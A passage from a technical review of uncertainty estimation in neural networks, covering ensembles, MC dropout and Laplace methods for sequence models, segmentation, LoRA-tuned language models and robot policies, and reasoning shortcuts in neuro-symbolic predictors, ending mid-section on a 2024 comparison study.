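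Under shift, the right correction varies from one input to the next, but temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every input. Suppose three networks, each 90% confident after scaling, classify images as "cat" or "dog". On a clear photograph of a cat, all three predict "cat", and their average confidence is 0.90. On a distorted one, two predict "cat" and one predicts "dog", so the average confidence in "cat" falls to 0.63, although each network is still 90% confident in its own prediction. Separately trained networks disagree in this way more often than the masked versions of one network used in MC dropout, which is consistent with the better results of deep ensembles under shift.

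Detecting unfamiliar inputs depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, which temperature scaling usually changes little. In the earlier test of a CIFAR-10 network on house numbers, temperature scaling and the last-layer Laplace approximation each raised AUROC by less than one percentage point. Even the better of the three methods leave room for improvement. Gillis and Trappenberg give their top rating for detection to some single-pass methods that measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data.

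Temperature scaling may matter even more for the newer image models that are underconfident before ensembling. Averaging usually raises accuracy, but the averaged prediction can't be more confident than its members are on average. An ensemble of underconfident networks will therefore tend to be more underconfident than its members, unless its developer fits a temperature below 1 after averaging.

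## Sequences, images labelled pixel by pixel, and language models

Many networks predict a large number of linked labels at once, such as the words of a translation or the class of every pixel in a scan. Their confidence in each part can be well calibrated when their confidence in the whole is not, and vice versa. An ensemble's results also depend on whether it averages its members' predictions for the parts or for the whole. Training a large language model several times takes too much computation, so researchers usually apply the three methods to a small set of added weights. There, the Laplace approximation often lowers ECE the most, but its results vary, and temperature scaling is again hard to outperform.

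### Confidence in the parts and in the whole

Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes 20 words with a confidence of 0.95 in each, and each word is right with probability 0.95. These confidences are perfectly calibrated, but the probability that the whole transcript is right depends on how the errors are related. If they are independent, it is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. If they always occur together, it is 0.95. If no transcript contains more than one error, it is 0, because each of the 20 words is wrong in a different 5% of transcripts, which together make up 100%.

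Errors tend to cluster because some inputs are harder than others. If a speech recogniser gets 99% of words right in clear recordings and 91% in noisy ones, and the two kinds are equally common, its average word accuracy is 95%. For 20-word transcripts, 82% of the clear ones and 15% of the noisy ones are entirely right, which averages 48%. A recogniser that gave every word a confidence of 0.95 and multiplied these together would report 0.36 for each whole transcript, and so be underconfident.

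Averaging over models itself introduces dependence between outputs. For example, two models might each predict two binary outputs, treating the outputs as independent. Model A gives each output a probability of 0.9 of being 1, and model B gives each a probability of 0.1.

| Outputs | Model A | Model B | Average of the joint probabilities | Product of the averaged parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
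| 1, 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Each output has an averaged probability of 0.5 in both of the last two columns. But the outputs agree 82% of the time under the averaged joint probabilities and 50% of the time under the product. This difference matters if, for example, a logical rule requires the outputs to agree. The outputs are correlated under the averaged joint probabilities because it is uncertain which model is right. If the first output is 1, model A becomes more plausible, so the second output is probably 1 as well.

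### Translation and speech recognition

Translation systems and speech recognisers usually produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these conditional probabilities. An ensemble of $M$ such models can average whole sequences or average at every token:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\prod_{l} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, w_m) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \prod_{l}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, w_m).$$

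Only the first is a Bayesian average over whole sequences. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) compared the two using deep ensembles of ten translation models and six speech recognisers. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation, and higher is better.

| Test | One model | Averaging whole sequences | Averaging at every token |
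|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, BLEU | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.1 |
| English to French, BLEU | 45.4 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Clear speech, word error rate | 5.6% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Harder speech, word error rate | 14.7% | 12.6% | 11.3% |
| Harder speech, log loss per token | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Averaging at every token was slightly better throughout. Malinin and Gales suspect that it suits beam search, the usual way of generating text, which builds a sentence token by token and keeps only the few best beginnings. Beam search cannot explain the result in the last row, because computing the log loss of a known transcript involves no search. Averaging at every token may also do better because the ensemble members give low probabilities to different correct tokens. If one model gives two correct words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.9, averaging whole sequences gives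 the pair a probability of 0.45, while averaging at every token gives 0.49.

Computing the exact entropy over whole sequences is infeasible because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $10^{89}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Malinin and Gales therefore estimated uncertainty from the few candidates that beam search had already found, and divided by length so that sentences did not look more uncertain just because they were longer.

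To test error detection, they replaced the most uncertain outputs with correct ones and measured how fast quality improved. A score of 100% means the uncertainties rank the outputs perfectly by quality, and 0% means they don't help. The best measure was the negative log probability of the generated sequence. On harder speech, it scored 72% when computed by averaging at every token and 68% when computed from whole sequences. On German translations, the scores were nearly equal, at 45.8% and 45.5%. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between the members, scored 67% on the speech but only 27% on the translations. The translation scores are hard to interpret because a good translation that uses different words from the reference counts as a bad one.

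Disagreement was much more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. When the English-to-German ensemble received French sentences, it often copied them to the output with high confidence. The sequence's log probability therefore made French look more familiar than English, with an AUROC of 22%. A measure of disagreement, reverse mutual information, reached 80%. It is the average of

$$\ln\frac{\text{ensemble's probability of the sequence}}{\text{one member's probability of the sequence}}$$

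over the members and the candidate sequences. The members all copied the French, but apparently not with the same probability. On English sentences with their words shuffled, the AUROC was 83% with log probability and 97% with reverse mutual information.

### Pixels and boxes

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so a 512 by 512 image has 262,144 outputs. The usual uncertainty map shows the average probability at each pixel but not how the pixels' labels are correlated. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and for a patch of 1,000 pixels in a scan, one gives each pixel a probability of 0.9 of being tumour and the other gives it 0.1. The averaged map shows 0.5 across the patch. A doctor who treats the pixels as independent would expect a tumour of about 500 pixels and practically rule out one larger than 800. Under the two members' separate predictions, the tumour covers either about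 900 pixels or about 100, so the chance that it exceeds 800 is about one half. Keeping each member's map preserves this information.

Object detectors also have many linked outputs, since several numbers describe each box. Zhang and colleagues compared MC dropout, the linearised Laplace approximation and their own faster version of the Laplace method on a self-driving car's detector that works from laser scans. They did not include an ensemble. They called a box uncertain if its uncertainty was above the average for the method being tested, and used measures that Mukhoti and Gal had proposed for segmentation.

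| | MC dropout | Linearised Laplace | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate boxes among the certain ones | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Uncertain boxes among the inaccurate ones | 9% | 14% | 40% |
| Boxes either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain | 87% | 64% | 62% |
| Time per scan | 0.5 s | 10.6 s | 0.5 s |

None of the three methods was much help in finding inaccurate boxes. The faster version caught 40% of them, but the figures together imply that it marked about 36% of all boxes as uncertain, and marking the same number at random would have caught 36% of the inaccurate ones. MC dropout marked only about 6% as uncertain and caught 9%. Linearised Laplace marked about 31% and caught 14%, which is worse than chance.

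The faster version is also supposed to approximate linearised Laplace, so the gap between 14% and 40% is suspicious. This version estimates derivatives by moving the weights a small step, and increasing the step from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ reduced the 40% to 1%. Numerical error may therefore explain part of the result.

### Adapters for language models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model without changing its original weights. For a weight matrix $W_0$, it learns a small correction,

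$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has only a few columns, often eight, and $A$ has the same number of rows. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, but its adapter, $A$ and $B$ together, has 65,536.

All three methods can treat the adapters as the only uncertain weights. MC dropout randomly switches off inputs to the adapters, and an ensemble trains several sets of adapters on the same frozen model. Laplace-LoRA, which Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, puts a Gaussian around the trained adapters, using KFAC and linearised predictions. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions and took its confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, repeated the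 comparison on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1.

Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence, and OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions. The last column gives results on college physics for models tuned on OpenBookQA.

| Method | Llama 2, Winogrande | Llama 2, OpenBookQA | Llama 3.1, Winogrande | Llama 3.1, OpenBookQA | Llama 3.1, physics |
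|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 67.4%, 0.312 | 78.7%, 0.161 | 77.9%, 0.170 | 87.9%, 0.098 | 42.4%, 0.384 |
| MC dropout | 67.8%, 0.294 | 79.5%, 0.150 | 78.0%, 0.161 | 87.2%, 0.098 | 46.5%, 0.331 |
| Adapter ensemble | 68.0%, 0.247 | 79.3%, 0.133 | 78.8%, 0.147 | 87.4%, 0.082 | 44.4%, 0.268 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 67.3%, 0.021 | 78.9%, 0.064 | 76.1%, 0.042 | 87.9%, 0.089 | 46.2%, 0.132 |

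MC dropout barely changed calibration, and the ensembles removed only part of the error. Adapter ensembles are limited because their members share all the original weights, and so share whatever mistakes the model learned in pretraining. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE in four of the five columns. But on OpenBookQA with Llama 3.1, its log loss was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for plain fine-tuning, so its slightly lower ECE there is not a clear improvement.

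The weak result for MC dropout may depend on its fixed dropout rate. Zhang, Ren and colleagues propose a method that switches each column of $B$ on or off together with the matching row of $A$, and learns the probability of each switch with the same kind of soft switch as concrete dropout. The method adds only 520 parameters and lowered ECE to 0.078 on Winogrande and 0.031 on OpenBookQA. Switching off a fixed number of pairs at random did worse, even with the best number for each task.

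They did not test temperature scaling, but Yang and colleagues did, holding out a fifth of the training data to fit the temperature and the Laplace prior. Laplace-LoRA then had lower ECE than temperature scaling on five of six tasks, but its log loss was at most 0.05 lower.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark built mainly on the Qwen3 family of models. On hard science questions, the smallest model's ECE was 0.363 before correction, 0.084 with temperature scaling, 0.057 with Laplace-LoRA, 0.245 with an ensemble of ten adapters and 0.348 with MC dropout. The next larger model's ECE was 0.200 before correction, 0.064 with temperature scaling and 0.183 with Laplace-LoRA. On easier questions, Laplace-LoRA raised that model's ECE from 0.084 to 0.159 but halved its log loss, which suggests that it overcorrected and made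 the model underconfident.

The benchmark also found that Laplace-LoRA needs far more memory than the other methods when making predictions. Yang and colleagues had reported only 1% to 5% extra memory, but they measured it during fine-tuning and while fitting the Gaussian. As the Winogrande training set grew from 160 examples to 10,234, all the methods converged to similar results. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that a developer who only wants calibrated answers should collect validation data and fit a temperature. They found Bayesian adapters more useful for choosing which examples to label next. Most of the adapters beat plain fine-tuning on log loss in that task, but Laplace-LoRA did not.

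Chun and colleagues report no ECE for language models, but their results are another reason for caution. They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on OpenBookQA with Llama 3.1. The AUROC was 82% for plain fine-tuning (accuracy 87.1%), 83% for MC dropout (86.4%), 81% for an ensemble of three (83.5%) and 41% for Laplace-LoRA (86.1%). The 41% means Laplace-LoRA tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. That is hard to reconcile with its calibration elsewhere, and a fault in this implementation seems more likely than a general property of the method.

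### Does post-training make language models overconfident?

Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after pretraining it on large amounts of text, including teaching it to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's results from 2023, in which a pretrained model was reasonably well calibrated but became poorly calibrated after instruction tuning. Newer evidence suggests that fine-tuning for a single task also worsens calibration, though not always. Samplawski and colleagues measured accuracy and log loss before and after plain LoRA tuning. The last column gives the log loss of a model that assigns every answer the same probability.

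| Task | Accuracy before and after | Log loss before and after | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions | 91%, 92% | 0.95, 0.83 | 1.39 |
| Winogrande, 640 examples | 51%, 76% | 1.66, 2.61 | 0.69 |
| Logic circuits | 39%, 84% | 2.01, 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Questions about medical scans | 79%, 89% | 0.78, 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Matching formulas to plots | 67%, 97% | 1.92, 0.09 | 1.39 |
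| Mathematics with diagrams | 50%, 51% | 1.75, 4.76 | 1.39 |

Tuning raised accuracy on every task, but it also raised log loss on three of them. The models made fewer mistakes but were far more confident in their remaining mistakes. Log loss fell sharply on the two tasks with 10,000 training examples, where accuracy also rose the most. The increase in overconfidence therefore seems to come from tuning on too little useful data.

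The models were often overconfident before this tuning too. On five of the six tasks, their log loss was worse than equal probabilities would have given. A very high temperature makes all the probabilities nearly equal, so some temperature above 1 must have improved these results. The models used for the three image tasks were already instruction-tuned, which fits OpenAI's finding. But the benchmark did not test the same models without instruction tuning, so it cannot show that instruction tuning was the cause.

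### Sampling answers from one model

A popular way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. This measures the spread of the model's output distribution. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3, a thousand samples will contain the two answers in roughly those proportions. You can't tell from them whether another model that fits the training data equally well would give "Canberra" 0.99 or 0.2.

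Either kind of uncertainty can be high while the other is low. A model asked to name any prime number may give a different correct answer each time without lacking any knowledge. Conversely, a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in every sample, even if a second training run would have produced a different answer. Samplawski and colleagues note that sampling is often effective but cannot probe uncertainty about the weights, which requires several models or several draws of the adapters. Zhang, Ren and colleagues used several adapter draws to answer trivia questions in free text, and took the agreement among the responses as the confidence. Accuracy was 66.9% and ECE 0.052.

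### Robot policies

Robot policies have the same limitation. Keller and colleagues studied one that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the next 50 actions, each as seven numbers. Variation among action sequences sampled from it would reflect both the policy's uncertainty and the fact that a robot can often do a task in several good ways.

Their own score, based on distance from the training demonstrations, also needs only one policy. On simulated household tasks, it performed about as well as a two-policy ensemble at predicting which tasks would fail and at choosing new demonstrations to collect, and was up to about 50 times faster to compute. The demonstrations covered some tasks better than others, and the standard tests mostly measure whether a score reflects those differences in coverage. They are a weak test of whether a score can predict which attempts at the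 same task will fail, because random variation in how the robot carries out its actions hides much of the difference.

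## How neuro-symbolic predictors become confidently wrong

Neuro-symbolic predictors can become certain of the wrong concepts because training checks only whether their final labels are correct. When two sets of concepts lead to the same label, the data gives no reason to prefer the correct set. Most of these predictors also estimate each concept separately, which usually prevents them from dividing their confidence between the two sets. In 2025 researchers disagreed about how much harm estimating concepts separately does. Their experiments suggest that it does little harm when the rules and data determine what every concept means, and a lot when they don't.

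### From concepts to labels

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a simplified driving task. A network takes a dashcam image and outputs a probability for each concept, such as 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". A fixed rule then labels the image "must stop" if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and "may go" otherwise.

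Several combinations of concepts can lead to the same label, so the probability of a label is a sum over all the combinations for which the rules give it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,\beta(c)=y} p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $c$ is a combination of concept values and $\beta(c)$ is the label that the rules assign to $c$. If the predictor treats the two concepts as independent, a red light alone has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, a pedestrian alone 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and both together 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The rules assign "stop" to all three combinations, so "stop" has a probability of 0.92.

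Training adjusts the network to lower the log loss on the label, while the rules stay fixed. Developers seldom annotate the concepts because that takes a lot of work, so the network gets feedback about a concept only through that concept's effect on the predicted label.

The sum can be very long, since 21 yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with neural networks, computes it exactly by first compiling the rules into a more compact form. The semantic loss penalizes the network during training by the negative logarithm of the same sum, and the trained network can then predict labels without the rules. Logic Tensor Networks replace "true" and "false" with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and train the network to make the rules as true as possible. The three systems differ when the network is uncertain about the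 concepts, but if it has learned to follow the rules and is certain of one combination, they all give the same label.

### Right labels from the wrong concepts

Suppose the network has swapped two concepts, so that it labels pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians.

| In the image | Concepts the network reports | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop |
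| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop |

The network predicts every label correctly, so its training loss is the same as that of a network that assigns the concepts their correct meanings. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still gives the right labels on the training data. The example comes from a 2023 paper by Marconato, Teso and colleagues, one of the first formal analyses of the problem. More training images would not help, even if they covered every combination and contained no labelling errors.

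Measuring the calibration of the labels cannot distinguish the two networks either, because their label probabilities can be identical, which makes their ECE, log loss and Brier score equal. The uncertainty here is model uncertainty, since the images themselves need not be ambiguous.

A shortcut does no harm if the user only wants correct labels under the original rules. Marconato and colleagues describe what can go wrong when someone reuses the concepts. An ambulance might use the same network with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency if nobody is in the road. If the shortcut swaps pedestrians and red lights, the network would classify a pedestrian as a red light and the ambulance would drive on. Even in the original car, the explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would be wrong, because it would cite a red light that isn't there. A formal check that the car always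 stops for pedestrians would also be unreliable, because it depends on the network identifying pedestrians correctly.

Models can also predict labels much better than concepts on real images. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images labelled with safe actions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72% for actions but only 34% for concepts, yet the model was very confident about the concepts. Some of the gap may come from ordinary recognition errors, because small or distant objects are hard to detect.

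### Every shortcut in MNIST-Half

MNIST-Half is small enough that one can work out all the shortcuts by hand. The input is two images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, and the label is their sum. The training set contains only the pairs 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. One network reads both images, and a fixed rule adds the results.

Write $r(d)$ for the digit that the network reports when the image shows $d$. To get every training label right, it must satisfy four equations:

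$$r(0)+r(0)=0,\quad r(0)+r(1)=1,\quad r(2)+r(3)=5,\quad r(2)+r(4)=6.$$

The first equation gives $r(0)=0$, and the second then gives $r(1)=1$. The other two give $r(3)=5-r(2)$ and $r(4)=6-r(2)$. The network can't report a digit above 4, so $r(2)$ must be at least 2, which leaves three possible readings:

| | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 | Sum for 2 + 3 | Sum for 2 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
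| Correct reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Shortcut | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Shortcut | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, found the same three readings by computer search. They point out that requiring the network to use each digit exactly once leaves only the correct reading, because one shortcut uses 3 twice and the other uses 1 twice. Ordinary training does not require this.

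Both shortcuts have the same accuracy on individual digits. The seven ordered training pairs are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 0, 2 + 3, 3 + 2, 2 + 4 and 4 + 2. Together they contain four 0s, two 1s, four 2s, two 3s and two 4s. Each shortcut gets only the 0s and 1s right, so if the pairs are equally common, its concept accuracy is 6/14, or 42.9%.

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on this task, with five runs of each. Label accuracy was at least 90% and concept accuracy was about 43% for all three methods. An average this close to 42.9% suggests that practically every run learned a shortcut, since one correct run in five would have raised the average to about 54%. If the three readings were equally likely, all 15 runs would miss the correct one only 0.2% of the time, so training seems to favour the shortcuts here.

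The calculation also accounts for the results on the 18 pairs, counting each order separately, that were not in the training set. With either shortcut, the predictor gets only the pair 1 + 1 right. If the pairs are equally common, that gives a label accuracy of 5.6% and a concept accuracy of 14/36, or 38.9%. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues measured a label accuracy barely above zero and a concept accuracy of about 40%. The training data determine the meaning of 0 and, through the pair 0 + 1, the meaning of 1, although they describe 0 as the only such digit.

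Adding the pair 2 + 2 to the training set would rule out both shortcuts, because only $r(2)=2$ gives a sum of 4. More labelled images would not fix the driving example, because its rule treats pedestrians and red lights identically, so every image fits both readings.

### Why separate probabilities force a commitment

If three readings fit the data and rules and there is no other reason to prefer one, a predictor should give each a probability of 1/3. For an image of a 2, it should give probability 1/3 to each of the digits 2, 3 and 4, and for an image of a 3, to each of 3, 2 and 1. It should be nearly certain about images of 0 and 1. Shortcut awareness means having low confidence on exactly those concepts whose meaning the data and rules don't determine.

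Most neuro-symbolic predictors cannot do this because they make the independence assumption. They predict each concept separately and multiply the results:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_i p(c_i \mid x).$$

If the network gives equal probability to three possible readings of each image, the images 2 and 3 have nine possible pairs of readings, each with a probability of 1/9. Only (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1) add up to 5, so the correct sum gets a probability of 1/3 and the log loss is 1.10. A network that is certain of any one of these three pairs has a loss of 0. Training therefore pushes the network towards certainty, although the data don't favour the pair it ends up with over the other two.

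When the network predicts each digit separately, any doubt about a digit puts some probability on a wrong sum. If the first image could be a 2 or a 3, the second would have to be a 3 in one case and a 2 in the other, but a separately predicted digit can't depend on the first one. A joint distribution over both digits avoids the problem. It can give each of the three pairs a probability of 1/3 and all other pairs zero, which leaves each digit as uncertain as it should be and still makes the sum 5 for certain.

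Developers accept the independence assumption because it saves a lot of computation. For 20 yes-or-no concepts, a network that assumes independence needs only 20 outputs, while one that represents an unrestricted joint distribution needs about a million.

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with assuming independence using a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. If the network treats the two lights as independent, with probabilities $p_r$ and $p_g$ of being on, the rule holds with probability $1 - p_r\,p_g$. This equals 1 only if $p_r$ or $p_g$ is zero. Training on the rule alone therefore makes the network certain that one particular light is off, even if nothing in the image indicates which. A joint distribution that doesn't assume independence only has to rule out both lights being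 on, and can divide its probability among the other three possibilities in any way.

They proved that, in general, an independent predictor reaches zero loss only if the concepts it is certain about guarantee the label by themselves. They also found that these solutions are usually disconnected, so once training has settled on one, moving gradually to another means passing through higher loss. In MNIST-Half, for example, halfway between reading 2 + 3 correctly and reading it as 3 + 2, each digit has two possible values, each with a probability of 0.5. The correct sum then also has a probability of 0.5, and the log loss is 0.69 instead of zero.

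### The independence theorem

In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), the same researchers connect this argument to shortcuts by asking when an independent predictor can divide its confidence among several readings and still get every label right. They prove that, for every input, some concepts must have the same value in all the readings, and the remaining concepts must take every possible combination of values across the readings. All of these combinations must give the right label.

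The condition fails for an image that shows a pedestrian and no red light. The image's two readings are "pedestrian, no red light" and "red light, no pedestrian". Both concepts differ between these readings, so meeting the condition would also require the reading "neither", which means "go".

| Predictor | Pedestrian | Red light | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, certain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
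| Swapped, certain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertain, separate probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Uncertain, joint distribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An independent predictor can still express other kinds of uncertainty. If it assigns probability 1 to "pedestrian", it can assign any probability to "red light", because the car has to stop either way. But it can't express uncertainty about which of the two it has detected.

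A stricter version of the theorem requires that the predictor can weight the readings in any proportion, such as 90 to 10. This is possible only if, for each input, the readings yield at most two combinations of concept values, and these differ in a single concept. That happens, for example, when the rules use only the first of two concepts to determine the label. Van Krieken and colleagues consider such rules of little practical use.

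The theorem assumes that each input has one true combination of concepts and that the rules give each combination one label. It holds even if the network can compute any function of the input, so a larger network would not help. But it applies only to a single predictor. An ensemble can avoid this limit because averaging the joint probabilities of several independent predictors creates dependence between the concepts, as in the earlier example of two models with two binary outputs.

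When the input does not reveal all the concepts, assuming they are independent can be wrong even without a shortcut. Suppose glare hides a traffic light that is certainly either red or green. The correct distribution assigns a probability of 0.5 to each colour and 0 to "both" and "neither". Treating the colours as independent, each with a probability of 0.5, would give "both" and "neither" a probability of 0.25 each.

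### Twenty runs on the XOR task

To see what training does in practice, van Krieken and colleagues used pairs of images of 0s and 1s, each labelled by whether the two digits differ (exclusive or, or XOR). Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 leaves every label the same, and this is the only shortcut because one network reads both images. A predictor that reflected this ambiguity would give each digit a probability of 0.5, but if it assigned the two digits separate probabilities, the label would also have a probability of 0.5.

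All 20 runs learned to predict the labels. Nine learned the correct digits and 11 learned them swapped, about the even split expected by chance. Concept accuracy averaged 45%, with each run close to either 100% or 0%. The swapped networks were almost always wrong about the digits and almost fully confident, so their concept ECE was close to 1, while that of the correct networks was close to 0. The average across all runs was 0.55, which matches the share of swapped runs.

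### The objection from traffic lights

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, had tested the traffic-light example from 2024 and reached the opposite conclusion. They represented each light by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labelled each pair of images by whether at most one light was on. A separate network for each light learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly from these labels alone.

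They traced the 2024 result to its choice of training examples. That analysis used only inputs that obey the rule, whereas the original semantic loss also uses inputs that break it. When they left out the pairs with both lights on, their networks predicted "both off" for every input, even when both lights were on. They concluded that the false certainty came from the missing examples, not from the independence assumption.

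They also tested a network that did not assume independence and had one output for each of the four combinations of lights. It did worse, favouring the same one of the three allowed combinations for every input that obeyed the rule.

Zombori and colleagues had already proved why this happens in a single-layer network and seen the same effect in deep networks. The usual loss falls as the total probability of the allowed answers rises, and each training step increases the lead of whichever is ahead. Gradient descent raises an allowed answer's logit in proportion to $p/S - p$, where $p$ is that answer's probability and $S$ is the allowed answers' total. If two allowed answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, then $S$ is 0.6 and their logits rise in proportion to 0.27 and 0.13. An accidental lead at the start of training can therefore grow until one answer has nearly all the probability.

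### Comparing the two tasks

In reply, van Krieken and colleagues point out that the traffic-light task has no shortcut for an independent predictor. The only pairs that break the rule have two 1s, so the network must learn to read a 1 as "on". A pair with one 1 and one 0 obeys the rule, so the network must then read the 0 as "off". This leaves only the correct reading, so the network is right to be certain of it. The XOR training set contained both labels, so missing examples can't explain that result.

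They then tested three designs on both tasks. The separate design predicts each digit independently, the joint design has one output for each combination of digits, and the sequential design predicts the first digit, then the second given the first. They also compared the usual loss with an even-spread loss, which is lowest when all combinations that fit the label have equal probability. Every version in the table predicted at least 99.7% of the labels correctly.

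| Design and loss | Traffic lights, concept accuracy | Traffic lights, concept ECE | XOR, concept accuracy | XOR, concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, usual | 99.9% | 0.002 | 45.0% | 0.550 |
| Joint, usual | 69.3% | 0.297 | 53.6% | 0.450 |
| Joint, even-spread | 75.7% | 0.008 | 45.6% | 0.066 |
| Sequential, usual | 99.9% | 0.001 | 45.0% | 0.550 |
| Sequential, even-spread | 88.8% | 0.150 | 51.0% | 0.102 |

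The traffic-light results support Faronius and Dos Martires. Independence did no harm there, and the joint design was much worse because it could not distinguish the three allowed combinations. In the XOR task, no method can reliably exceed 50% concept accuracy because the labels fit both readings equally well, so calibration is the more useful comparison, and the separate design did badly on it. With the even-spread loss, that design did not even learn the XOR labels, because the loss is lowest when both digits have a probability of 0.5.

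Dropping the independence assumption was not enough either. With the usual loss, the joint and sequential designs were also badly overconfident on XOR. Van Krieken and colleagues present the sequential design as able to handle both tasks, but it needed a different loss for each. The usual loss gave excellent results on the traffic lights, while the even-spread loss improved calibration on XOR but worsened both accuracy and calibration on the traffic lights. To choose the right loss, a developer would have to know in advance whether a task has shortcuts.

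Faronius and Dos Martires also argue that DeepProbLog can represent any probability distribution, because its programs can combine independent random choices in arbitrary ways. Van Krieken and colleagues agree, but reply that this requires adding random choices to the program, whereas researchers usually test predictors on benchmarks with fixed programs.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues take a position between the two in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), a paper from a workshop held that October. They call independence "a modelling choice, not a general requirement" of the field. They accept that the results on shortcuts hold for predictors that assume independence, but not that the results reveal a limit of all neuro-symbolic systems. This position fits both sets of experiments.

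### How hard it is to rule out shortcuts

Developers could avoid the problem by checking, before training, that the rules and examples allow only one reading. Takemura and colleagues proved that this check is coNP-complete when network outputs and concepts must match one to one. One unintended reading is enough to prove that a shortcut exists, and a computer can quickly check that the reading satisfies the rules. Confirming that no shortcut exists is as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. No known method does that efficiently for every formula, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

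Testing whether two concepts can be swapped does not find every shortcut. Suppose a network has three outputs with values 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each output after the first to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The intended reading is (0, 1, 2), and swapping any two values breaks a rule. But (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy the rules, so the test would miss two shortcuts.

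The worst case need not arise in practice. Takemura and colleagues searched for alternative readings in eight benchmark tasks with up to 21 network outputs. Each search took less than a second, though they stopped counting at 10,000 readings.

| Task | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that use each concept once |
|---|---|---|
| XOR with digits | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums of selected digit pairs) | 35 | 1 |
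| BDD-OIA (driving) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The figure for the driving task overstates the ambiguity by an unknown amount, because the search used only a few artificial examples and the full training set may rule out many of these readings. Requiring the network to use each concept exactly once removed every shortcut in only two of the eight tasks.

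## The three methods applied to neuro-symbolic predictors

Only one study appears to have tested all three methods on neuro-symbolic predictors, and none corrected overconfidence about concepts. MC dropout made almost no difference. The Laplace approximation helped somewhat on digits but made the labels less well calibrated, and deep ensembles gave small, uneven improvements. MC dropout and the Laplace approximation both vary a single trained network, which has usually learned only one interpretation of the concepts. An ensemble can combine several interpretations, but only if its members learn different ones.

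### How the 2024 study tested them

Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on labels alone. They applied deep ensembles, MC dropout and the Laplace approximation to the network that extracts the concepts, and averaged the results over five random seeds. For MNIST-Half, they used 2,940 training examples, 420 test examples with the same digit pairs, and 1,080 test examples with pairs that were not in the training set.

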